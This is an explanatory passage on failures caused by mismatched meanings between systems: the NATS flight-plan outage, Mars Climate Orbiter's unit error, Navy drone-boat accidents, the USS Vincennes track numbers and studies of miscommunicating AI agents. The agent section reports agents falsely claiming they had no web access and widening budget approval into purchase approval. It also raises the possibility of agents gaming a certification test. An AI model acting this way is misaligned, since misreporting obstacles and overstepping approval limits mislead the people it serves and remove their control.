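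Eurocontrol converted the plan into a European format called ADEXP. The converted message kept the airline's route and added a much longer list of waypoints, with an estimated time for each. Eurocontrol forwarded it four hours before the aircraft was due to enter UK airspace.

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, received the flight plan. According to its investigation report, a program called FPRSA-R had to extract the UK part of the route and pass it to the system that supplies controllers with flight data. The program used the long list to find the waypoints where the route entered and left UK airspace, APSOV and SITET. It then looked for both points in the airline's own version of the route.

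The airline's plan listed APSOV but not SITET, because it named only an airway for that stretch. This is allowed, so the program then tried the waypoints beyond the UK boundary in turn.

| Waypoint in the long list | Is the code in the airline's route? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | no | program tries the next waypoint |
| ETRAT | no | program tries the next waypoint |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | yes, but it means Devils Lake, North Dakota | program accepts it as the exit |
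| LGL | yes | program never gets this far |

The aircraft was due to pass Devils Lake almost six hours before it entered UK airspace, and Deauville six minutes after it left. The program compared only the letters, DVL, so it produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. If it had searched only the part of the airline's route after APSOV, it would have found no DVL and moved on to LGL, which would have given it a usable exit.

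The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. The failure also required the two waypoints that shared a code to lie on opposite sides of the UK, with the second near the point where the flight left UK airspace. The airline's route had to include the first waypoint but omit both the second and the actual exit point.

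The system had processed more than 15 million plans in five years without receiving one with this combination, which is why NATS calls it extremely rare. Five years without such a plan was little reason to expect that one would never arrive.

### Why one flight plan stopped the whole system

When the program could not extract a valid route, it raised a "critical exception", an error it could handle only by stopping. It then switched to maintenance mode so that it could not send controllers data that might be wrong. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

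The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which protected it if a part broke. But it ran the same software as the main system, so it repeated the same error, as the second of Amazon's drones did. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main system.

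NATS gave the panel two reasons why the program did not reject just the one plan. The error had interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue so that a person could handle it. The software also could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones can amend earlier ones and may make no sense without them.

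These arguments became much less convincing in June 2024, when an engineer at NATS ran the same plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version detected that the exit came before the entry, sent the plan for manual processing and carried on with the others. Frequentis Comsoft had rewritten this part of the program in 2021 to handle a change in how aircraft use Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the test. NATS had not known about the test. It had tried the new version on more than 400,000 flight plans, but none had the combination that caused the failure.

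The fault was partly an implementation error. A NATS design guide described logic that would have made the program ignore a duplicate waypoint before the entry point, but Frequentis Comsoft missed it when writing the code in both 2018 and 2021. NATS had also not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, which left the specification weaker than it should have been.

### Six hours to remove one message

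Restarting FPRSA-R did not help. The system that forwarded messages to it removed each message from its queue only after FPRSA-R confirmed that it had finished processing that message. FPRSA-R never finished processing this plan, so every time engineers reconnected the two systems, the plan arrived again and caused another shutdown.

The engineers had paused new messages, but they did not realise this one was waiting in a separate queue. They also could not identify the plan from the program's error log.

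| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | the main and backup systems stop |
| 08:59 | on-site engineers try restarting the software |
| 10:12 | an on-call specialist agrees to come in after remote help fails |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | the specialist arrives, and full restarts fail over the next 40 minutes |
| 12:30 | the limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts Frequentis Comsoft |
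| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft tells staff how to isolate the message |
| 13:00 | the limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | the last restrictions end |

The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, found a workaround in 19 minutes, and the system was running again less than two hours after NATS made contact. If NATS had called at 9 a.m. and the work had gone at the same pace, the system would have been restored just before the first restrictions began. The work might have taken longer, since Frequentis Comsoft said that the earlier work by NATS's engineers had helped it rule out several causes. NATS accepts that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the failure.

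In the meantime, staff typed in flight plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, while the automatic system typically handled about 800 at busy times. Their seven terminals were enough to correct the few plans that the software normally rejected. Waymo's remote assistants also had more work than they could handle during the San Francisco blackout.

NATS also had four hours of stored flight data, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and departure times, so NATS had to restrict traffic well before the data ran out.

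About 5,600 flights used UK airspace that day, compared with a forecast of about 7,500. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more. Some people did not get home until the end of the week, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were full. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

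### The case for stopping

Controllers use flight data to plan how to keep aircraft apart, so a wrong route could lead them to expect an aircraft in the wrong place. In the rule that compares p × H with D, H is then the harm of a mid-air collision, so even a very small p can justify a disruptive delay. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. If the only alternative had been to send controllers a route that made no sense, stopping would clearly have been right.

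The 2018 software shows there was another option. The aircraft was still four hours from UK airspace when its plan arrived, and typing in one plan would have used about a minute of the staff's capacity. Stopping everything also carried some risk. Many aircraft were already on their way, and NATS acknowledges that handling flights with incomplete information makes a controller's job significantly more complex. NATS restricted traffic to control that risk.

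NATS's concern that many plans might be affected deserves more weight, because a program that has just produced nonsense may be about to produce more. But the program could have checked. Suppose it had set the plan aside, processed the next ten and held back the results until all ten were done. At 800 plans an hour, this would have taken 45 seconds. If a general fault made half of all plans fail, the chance that ten in a row would succeed is

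(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000.

Testing ten plans would miss a fault that affected 1 plan in 100 about 90% of the time. But at that rate, only eight plans an hour would fail, and staff could type those in by hand. The program could count failures and stop if there were more than staff could handle. This test would miss a fault that produced believable but wrong routes, although the existing design would not have stopped for such a fault either.

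Keeping messages in order is a smaller obstacle, because the program could hold any later message about the same flight until a person had dealt with the original plan.

The Civil Aviation Authority's panel also concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine such data. In September 2023, NATS installed a fix that stops the program from searching the part of the route before the entry point. This prevents the DVL error but does not ensure that the program will handle other unexpected errors any better. In July 2024, the regulator said it would work with NATS to ensure the system could keep running after other kinds of error.

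### How a unit error moved a spacecraft

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 to study the Martian climate and relay data from Mars Polar Lander. The orbiter kept its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft when they speed up or slow down. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar array tended to twist the spacecraft, and the wheels had to spin ever faster to resist. Small thrusters fired periodically so that the wheels could slow down, and each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly.

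NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a program on the ground that calculated the effect of these firings. Engineers measure the effect as impulse, which is force multiplied by time. The program wrote the impulse to a file for the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so

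figure in the file = true impulse in newton-seconds / 4.45.

Suppose a firing had an impulse of 4.45 newton-seconds, a figure invented for this example. The program would record it as 1.00, and the navigation software would read that as 1.00 newton-second, underestimating the impulse by 78%. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in speed. The spacecraft had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch, so the firing would change its speed by 7.1 millimetres per second, but the navigation software would calculate only 1.6.

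If gravity and later corrections are left out, the difference of 5.5 millimetres per second moves the spacecraft about 470 metres from its expected position in a day, and 47 kilometres in 100 days.

The errors were also systematic, so they added up. A hundred equal errors in the same direction total a hundred times one error, while a hundred in random directions would largely cancel out and typically total about ten times one error.

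The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The original plan was to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day so that the twisting effect of sunlight would cancel out. Engineers later decided this was unnecessary, but the navigators did not hear about the decision or its effect on the spacecraft's path.

The error was hard to detect by tracking the spacecraft from Earth. The navigators relied heavily on the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows how fast the spacecraft is moving towards or away from Earth. The thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so they had little effect on the signal.

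On 15 September 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter made its last planned course correction. After that, the navigators' estimate of its closest distance to Mars kept falling.

| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| planned at the last course correction | 226 km |
| estimated during the following week | 150–170 km |
| estimated about an hour before arrival | as low as 110 km |
| lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
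| calculated after the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

The spacecraft fired its main engine on 23 September to enter orbit. Its signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than expected as it passed behind Mars, and never returned. The spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

### Warnings from April to September

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the thruster file because of errors in its format and in its data on the spacecraft's orientation. They relied on emails to learn when the thrusters had fired, and estimated the effects themselves. They began using the corrected file in April 1999, but its figures were still in the wrong unit, and within a week it was apparent that the file understated the effects of the firings.

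The spacecraft's own software correctly did the same calculation in metric units and transmitted the resulting changes in speed to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. As the spacecraft approached Mars, they compared estimates of its path from several methods. The estimates based on Doppler data alone consistently put it closer to the planet than the others did, but nobody resolved the disagreement.

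The navigators discussed these discrepancies informally and by email. JPL had a formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have required someone to follow up. In its second report, NASA (2000) concluded that proper use of this procedure would have ensured that the team resolved the discrepancies. Staffing was also thin, with a single navigator assigned to the orbiter in a group running three Mars missions at once.

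Four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft's engineers about the discrepancies, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later. If they had consulted the engineers in April, they would have had more than five months to correct the spacecraft's course.

The team had one more chance to save the mission shortly before arrival, when they discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the spacecraft's path. They had not prepared or tested it, the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it, and changing the orbit might have delayed the orbiter's work for Mars Polar Lander. An untested manoeuvre would have been risky, and an estimate of 110 kilometres still left 30 kilometres to spare, though that margin was not reassuring when the estimate had just fallen by at least 40 kilometres. It would have been better to act earlier in the week, when the estimates first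 fell well below the plan.

NASA did not put all the blame on its contractor, Lockheed Martin. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*, Carl Pilcher, a NASA science director, blamed the failure of the systems meant to catch human error. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), Tom Gavin of JPL similarly described the problem as "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end". The contractor's program broke an explicit requirement, so this was an implementation error as well as a mismatch. But the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the program end to end. A test with one thruster firing of known impulse would have exposed the error before launch.

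### Checks of format and checks of meaning

An ambiguous name causes errors only in particular circumstances. "DVL" was the correct code for both waypoints, and the program failed only because this route included both. Reusing an identifier creates a similar ambiguity over time, as happened with track numbers aboard the warship USS Vincennes. A unit mismatch, by contrast, makes every figure wrong by the same factor.

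The DVL mix-up was also easier to notice than the unit error. It produced an impossible route within seconds, partly because the two places with that code are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. International standards require waypoints with the same code to be far apart, which makes confusion between them more obvious. If the other DVL had been just beyond Deauville, the program might have produced a wrong but believable route. The unit error produced a believable path that was slightly off and drifted further each week.

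A format check confirms that a message has the right structure and that each field contains the right kind of data. "DVL" is a valid waypoint code and 1.00 is a valid number, so both pass, even though neither shows which place or unit the sender meant.

| Check | "DVL" as the exit point | Thruster figure in the wrong unit |
|---|---|---|
| right kind of data in the right field | passes | passes |
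| known waypoint, or number within the usual range | passes | may pass |
| exit comes after entry | fails | does not apply |
| agrees with the spacecraft's own calculation | does not apply | fails |

Whether a range check would catch the unit error depends on how much the true figures vary. A figure of 1.00 would stand out if every firing had an impulse between 4 and 5 newton-seconds, but it would look normal if impulses ranged from 0.5 to 10.

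The program could have caught the DVL error using only the data already in the message. The long list gave an estimated time for every waypoint, so the program could have rejected any exit timed earlier than the entry. It could also have used those times to distinguish the two DVLs, which were almost seven hours apart.

The thruster file could be consistent with itself and still be wrong, so checking it required a second source of data. The spacecraft was already sending its own figures to Earth. In a single firing, a difference between those figures and the ground's might have looked like ordinary measurement error. Over several firings, the spacecraft's figures would have been about 4.45 times the ground's each time, and an engineer who knew the conversion factor could have recognised that ratio.

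## Drone boats and AI agents: software from different makers exchanging messages

In June 2025, a US Navy drone boat under tow accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. A few weeks later, during a test off California, a drone boat hit another that had stalled. An anonymous source told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software (*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, 2025, reprinted in Dawn). Blame for such accidents is often hard to assign to one company, because one firm may build the boat and another the software that steers it.

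### Two accidents off California

On 23 June, support boats were towing several GARC drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor. The 16-foot (5-metre) GARCs, built by BlackSea Technologies, were running autonomy software from either L3Harris or Anduril. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the most detailed account. The drones were supposed to stay in neutral, with a safety lock on their autonomy mode, until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on a drone running L3Harris's software. The drone went into autonomy mode, with a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects.

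The drone could not follow that rule while it was tied to another boat. It repeatedly sped up and slowed down, then swung across the front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. For reasons that remain unclear, it then turned back towards the towboat, until another captain put a boat in its way. The captain who had been thrown into the water was not seriously injured.

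The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. If Manson's account is right, the command had the same meaning for the operator and the drone's software, but the operator sent it unintentionally. The 80-metre rule looks more like an unforeseen situation, since it suits open water but doesn't provide suitable behaviour for a boat on a tow line. After the accident, the drones got a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their operating mode.

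Much less is known about the July collision. A Saronic drone boat had stopped unexpectedly, and officials were trying to fix its software when a BlackSea boat hit it from the starboard side. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat riding up over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing its course. Published accounts do not establish whether the moving boat detected the stationary one or was relying on position reports that had stopped. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

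A breakdown in communication could mean that a message was lost, that it arrived late, or that two programs interpreted it differently. Only the last would be an ontological mismatch, and no public account establishes that either accident involved one.

The Navy's plans create many opportunities for mismatches. The Defense Innovation Unit hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write software that can coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). If three such programs each had to control ten models of drone, engineers would have to test 30 combinations and repeat ten of those tests whenever they updated one program.

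### An order that passes every format check

AI agents built on language models often exchange requests in ordinary words, which leaves more room for misunderstanding than a fixed list of commands. In *The Syntactic-Semantic Internet* (2026), Tatipamula, Liu and colleagues point out that current protocols for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A, do not guarantee that the agents will interpret a message the same way.

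Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent orders 400 boxes of gloves from a supplier's sales agent. The order has a deadline of 18 December and the status "authorised".

| Word in the order | Meaning for the clinic's agent | Meaning for the supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|
| deadline | the day the gloves must arrive | the last day to dispatch them |
| authorised | a manager has approved the budget, but not yet the purchase | the customer has agreed to pay |

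The order passes the format check because 18 December is a real date and "authorised" is a permitted status. The supplier's agent charges the clinic and dispatches the gloves on 18 December. Although both agents acted correctly by their own definitions, the gloves arrive on the 21st, three days late, and the clinic has paid for a purchase nobody approved.

A trial period might not reveal the problem. With a delivery time of three days, the two meanings of "deadline" lead to different results only if the supplier dispatches the goods on the 16th, 17th or 18th. If 1 order in 20 leaves that late, a trial of 20 orders has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no such order.

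The clinic's agent could avoid this error by writing "the gloves must reach the clinic by 18 December". The supplier's agent could also ask what the deadline refers to, but it has no obvious reason to, because the order looks complete. Under the rule that compares p × H with D, asking is worthwhile even if a misunderstanding is unlikely, because it takes very little effort. The agent should mainly ask about words that trigger a payment or a delivery, since it would never finish an order if it queried every word.

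### How often agents misunderstand each other

The best-known figures come from Cemri and colleagues, who in 2025 classified the failures of AI agents working in teams. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that they attributed 41.77% of the failures to problems of specification, 36.94% to "inter-agent misalignment" and 21.30% to problems of verification. These are shares of all failures, so they do not measure how often a team fails.

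Inter-agent misalignment is also much broader than ontological mismatch. *ToMAS* (2026) defines it as a failure to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions, so it would include an agent that understands a message but ignores it.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and attributed 32.3% of failures to inter-agent misalignment. Failing to ask for clarification, the subcategory closest to the glove order, was at 6.8%. The small drop from 36.94% is poor evidence about whether newer models communicate better, because the tasks were different and a category's share can stay the same while the total number of failures falls.

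In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations. The models included Opus-5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6. In one case, an agent reported that it had no access to the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. Other agents took such reports to mean that there was no way to reach the web, and stopped trying.

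When agents passed work on, they also dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements, so approval of a budget could become approval of a purchase. No agent in any of the runs checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Some of the successful agents restated the agreed terms before filing them, so that both sides' records would match.

Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose kinds of failure, not to measure how common they are. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, removed or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs to measure the effects. The faults took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those ended in failure. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing but its format was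 still valid.

A word with two meanings also leaves the format valid, so it seems likely to cause silent failures too, although Zhou and colleagues did not test this. They found that changing how the agents were connected helped much more than changing the language model. In matched runs, a flat arrangement, which could give later agents another route to the same evidence, fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while a different model fixed 0.2% to 4.5%. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), similarly argue that better models alone will not be enough.

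None of these studies isolates cases in which two agents use the same word for different things, so ontological mismatch between current agents could account for anywhere from a negligible to a large share of the misalignment figures.

### Testing words on shared events

Agents can be tested for such differences before they work together. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing two agents the same set of events and asking both whether a term applies to each one. For example, the agents might review 100 past deliveries and label each "late", "not late" or "neutral". A public ledger records the answers so that outsiders can check them. The agents' internal definitions can differ as long as both agents apply the word in the same way.

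If one agent answers yes and the other no, they contradict each other. Suppose they do so on c of the k events for which both gave a definite answer. The observed rate is c/k, but a small sample can make two agents look more alike than they are. The test therefore calculates a cautious upper limit on the true rate:

u = [c + z²/2 + z√(c(1 − c/k) + z²/4)] / (k + z²).

At 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The test certifies a term only if u is no higher than a chosen threshold, written τ. Both agents must also have given definite answers on a large enough share of the events. From the formula, this is how many comparisons a term needs in order to pass:

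| Contradictions | τ = 10% | τ = 5% | τ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 52 | 133 |
| 1 | 42 | 87 | 222 |
| 2 | 58 | 118 | 300 |

After the test, the agents use only certified terms for decisions they have to agree on. They can still use other words for less important communication.

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with two agents and six colour words. Each run used 400 events to certify the words and then 600 to measure disagreement, with τ set to 5%. To imitate random error, the simulation changed 5% of answers to neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

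| Agents' meanings | Disagreement using all words | Disagreement using certified words | Average number of words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| different for some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

Even agents that gave words identical meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary. Reversing 1% of each agent's answers makes the agents contradict each other about 2% of the time, and a word with that contradiction rate can easily fail when the sample is small. For example, one contradiction in 50 comparisons gives an upper limit of 8.5% for the word's contradiction rate.

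In the bottom row, certification reduced disagreement by 96%, but no words passed certification in 95 of the 100 runs. Certifying nothing is right when meanings are random, but it leaves the agents with no shared vocabulary for important decisions.

Another study in the paper calculated that a stricter threshold leaves fewer words but makes the remaining ones more reliable. The paper suggests a threshold of 2% to 5% for safety-critical uses and 10% to 20% for exploratory ones. Going from 5% to 2% also makes testing take about two and a half times as long, as the earlier table shows.

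The only experiment with real language models used two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, as content moderators. The researchers trained each version on 150 examples, with labels chosen to make the two apply terms differently. Of the six terms they then tested on 120 scenarios, with τ at 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with those two.

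This is weak evidence of an improvement. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% can represent only one or two contradictions. If there were two in 76 comparisons, and the certified terms were no more reliable than the full set, a result at least that good would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. The agents also could no longer use "harmful", "misleading", "spam" or "escalate", and a moderator needs "harmful" and "escalate" for much of what it has to pass on.

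### What a certified word leaves out

A word can pass the test even if the agents disagree about the cases that matter most. Suppose the clinic's agent calls a delivery late if it arrives after the deadline, while the supplier's agent calls it late only if it leaves after the deadline. If 1 delivery in 60 leaves before the deadline but arrives after it, 120 past deliveries would contain about two contradictions, too few for "late" to fail at a 5% threshold. The agents would still disagree about every such delivery. Including more borderline events in the test would reveal the difference.

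The method also tests words one at a time. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents could therefore agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". They also assume that agents answer honestly, and argue that cheating would take more planning than current systems can probably manage. This argument offers little reassurance about agents that represent competing companies, because an owner could instruct an agent to give the expected answers during the test.

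An agent's use of a word can also change after certification, for example when a company updates its model. In a 50-round simulation, the researchers changed how one agent used a word in round 10. When the agents kept relying on the old certificates, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the test on new events removed the changed word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but the average number of certified words fell from 4.4 to 3.5.

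A further step, *renegotiation*, can restore lost words. The agent that has given more definite answers about a word sets the standard for its use. If the other agent adopts that usage and the pair pass a new test, the word returns to the shared vocabulary. Renegotiation raised the average to 4.0 words in the simulation.

Renegotiation makes the agents use a term consistently, but it does not check whether the meaning they chose is suitable. If the supplier's agent had given more definite answers about "authorised", the clinic's agent would have had to adopt the supplier's meaning. It would then have needed another word for cases where a manager had approved the budget but not the purchase. Schoenegger and colleagues describe renegotiation as a sketch, not a finished mechanism.

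### Repairing a meaning while machines are running

Factories face the same problem when they connect digital twins, software models that companies update with live data from their plants. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that reports its "capacity" in units per eight-hour shift. The customer's software divides the figure by eight, so it correctly converts 800 units per shift to 100 per hour.

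Later, the supplier redefines "capacity" as units per hour without telling the customer. The supplier now sends 100, but the customer's software still divides by eight, so the production plan assumes 12.5 units per hour. The same kind of error misdirected Mars Climate Orbiter.

A planner that learns from experience might make this error harder to find. When its plans fall short, it could adjust how it schedules work and partly compensate, but the faulty division by eight would remain. Sekar and Nezamoddini argue that these adjustments would hide the mistake. None of the studies they reviewed tested this directly.

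Their review covered 5,833 records and found 32 relevant studies. In every one, the people or software connecting the twins had set the translation rules before operation began, and no system repaired a rule while running. Some systems matched terms between companies once, at the start. Systems in two other studies detected and corrected changed meanings during operation, but only within one company.

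The review found no such system, but this doesn't prove that none exists. The review examined only open-access papers in full and did not search two major databases, Web of Science and the ACM Digital Library. In a sample of 860 records, the two screeners, one of them a language model, agreed on only 58%. The review also covers digital twins, so it is indirect evidence about AI agents, which can ask each other questions in ordinary language.

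Part of the difficulty is that a company can order its own engineers to use one definition across its systems, but it can't order a supplier to use it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that agents from different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

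Sekar and Nezamoddini describe what a working repair would require. The customer's software would store the rule "divide by eight" together with the version of the supplier's model for which an engineer wrote it, so that a new version would prompt a check. It would also compare reported capacity with actual deliveries. In the example, the supplier delivers 100 units per hour but the software calculates 12.5, so the comparison would reveal a discrepancy of a factor of eight. The software could then ask the supplier only whether "capacity" is per shift or per hour, without needing access to the rest of the supplier's model. An authorized person would approve the new rule.

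Until then, the software should pass on "capacity unknown" instead of 12.5. An unknown value may delay the production plan, but it gives the planner a reason to wait or ask for help, which 12.5 does not.

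## USS Vincennes, 1988: a track number that changed aircraft

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz because its crew believed the airliner was an attacking fighter. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's computer had first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and then changed the number to 4131. A few minutes later, 4474 referred to a US Navy jet more than 100 nautical miles (185 km) away. The captain, Will Rogers, recalled asking what 4474 was doing and hearing that it was descending. The jet may well have been descending, but the airliner was climbing.

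The crew decided to fire, so the Vincennes was not an autonomous machine. But its combat system, Aegis, automatically merged and renumbered the radar tracks that the crew had to work with.

The main source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The version published that year left out many of the data messages between ships. A fuller release with the same title includes the messages that show how the track numbers changed.

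### One aircraft with two numbers

US and allied warships shared their radar tracks over a radio data link called Link 11. The ship that reported an aircraft gave it a four-digit number, which the other ships also used. To prevent duplicates, each ship had its own block of numbers. The Vincennes had 4400 to 4576 and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had 3400 to 3576, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers.

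The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes detected it almost at once and reported it as track 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, a number outside its own block. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and dropped 4474.

Merging tracks is useful because the screens would otherwise have shown two aircraft where there was one. But Aegis did not alert the operators when it changed a track number. It also had an internal number for the airliner that stayed the same from detection to impact, but the operators could not see it. The Sides broke the numbering rules, but this made little difference, since a number from the ship's own block could have replaced 4474 in the same way.

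Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and reported a friendly strike aircraft as 4474. Dotterway identifies it as an A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman that another American ship, USS Spruance, had by chance given the same number. The blocks were meant to prevent such duplicates, but apparently did not when a ship brought tracks from one group of ships to another.

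| Iranian local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:17 | the Vincennes reports the airliner as 4474 |
| 10:18 | Aegis merges it with the Sides's track and adopts 4131 |
| 10:20 | crew members report an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | the Vincennes announces that it intends to fire at 20 nautical miles; HMS Manchester reports a friendly jet as 4474 |
| 10:22 | a console on the Vincennes displays the data for 4474 for five seconds; 40 seconds later the track disappears |
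| about 10:23:45 | the captain begins to hear that the airliner is descending |
| 10:24:05 | the captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | the first missile hits |

### The captain's question

Rogers said he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away. An operator could answer by selecting the aircraft's symbol on the screen or by typing its number. Selecting the symbol would have brought up the airliner under its new number. Someone typed 4474 instead and reported an aircraft at 12,000 feet, descending at 459 knots.

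If the exchange happened that way, it was an ontological mismatch. Rogers used "4474" to mean the aircraft coming from Bandar Abbas, but in the computer it referred to the jet. Unlike the waypoint code DVL, the number changed meaning within minutes, and someone who learned it at 10:17 had no reason to doubt it at 10:22.

The tapes support part of this account. They show that a console displayed 4474 for five seconds, with an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots, close to the figures Rogers recalled. They do not show who asked for the data or why. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, and Fogarty's timeline does not include the captain's question. The timeline gives only one altitude for the jet on the Vincennes's display, so it does not confirm that the jet was descending.

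*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's director of history, nevertheless presents the question and the mistaken answer as fact. But Roberts, in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), doubts that anyone will ever settle the matter. Roberts was Dotterway's thesis adviser, and in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995) the two examined how much the track numbers could have contributed.

Fogarty's report concludes that a "track crossover problem did not occur" because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. That is true, but it does not rule out confusion over 4474, so the track-number explanation is still possible.

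### Recorded altitudes and remembered ones

The ship's tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Its speed never exceeded 385 knots. Many of the crew remembered the flight quite differently.

| Distance from the Vincennes (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft |
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
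| 20 | 10,000 ft | 9,000 to 10,500 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 ft |
| 10 | 12,950 ft | 7,800 and 10,000 ft |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 ft | 6,000 to 7,000 ft |

Most of the recollections are roughly right until the airliner was 20 nautical miles from the ship, and most are badly wrong once it was within 15. The ship's radio warnings to the airliner fit the same pattern. The crew gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all of which matched the tapes. They were describing a climbing aircraft, although two of these warnings called it a fighter.

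Some of the recollections may be of events after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team found that the 7,800 feet one operator remembered matched the altitude of the falling, wrecked airliner 33 seconds after impact.

### Where the F-14 came from

The crew had identified the airliner as an F-14 before anyone could have confused it with the jet. They based this on its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, but the operator responsible for identification reported the Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

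Fogarty's team traced this to the unit that displayed transponder replies. When the operator selected the airliner as it took off, the unit began to monitor that position for replies. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the operator had to move the monitored area by hand, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, and the atmosphere that day carried radio signals unusually far.

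This was a second mismatch, because the operator meant to select an aircraft but the unit processed the selection as a place. The investigators never identified the aircraft that sent the code, but their explanation accounts for how a military reply could appear beside a civilian flight. It also fits the timing, unlike the track-number explanation.

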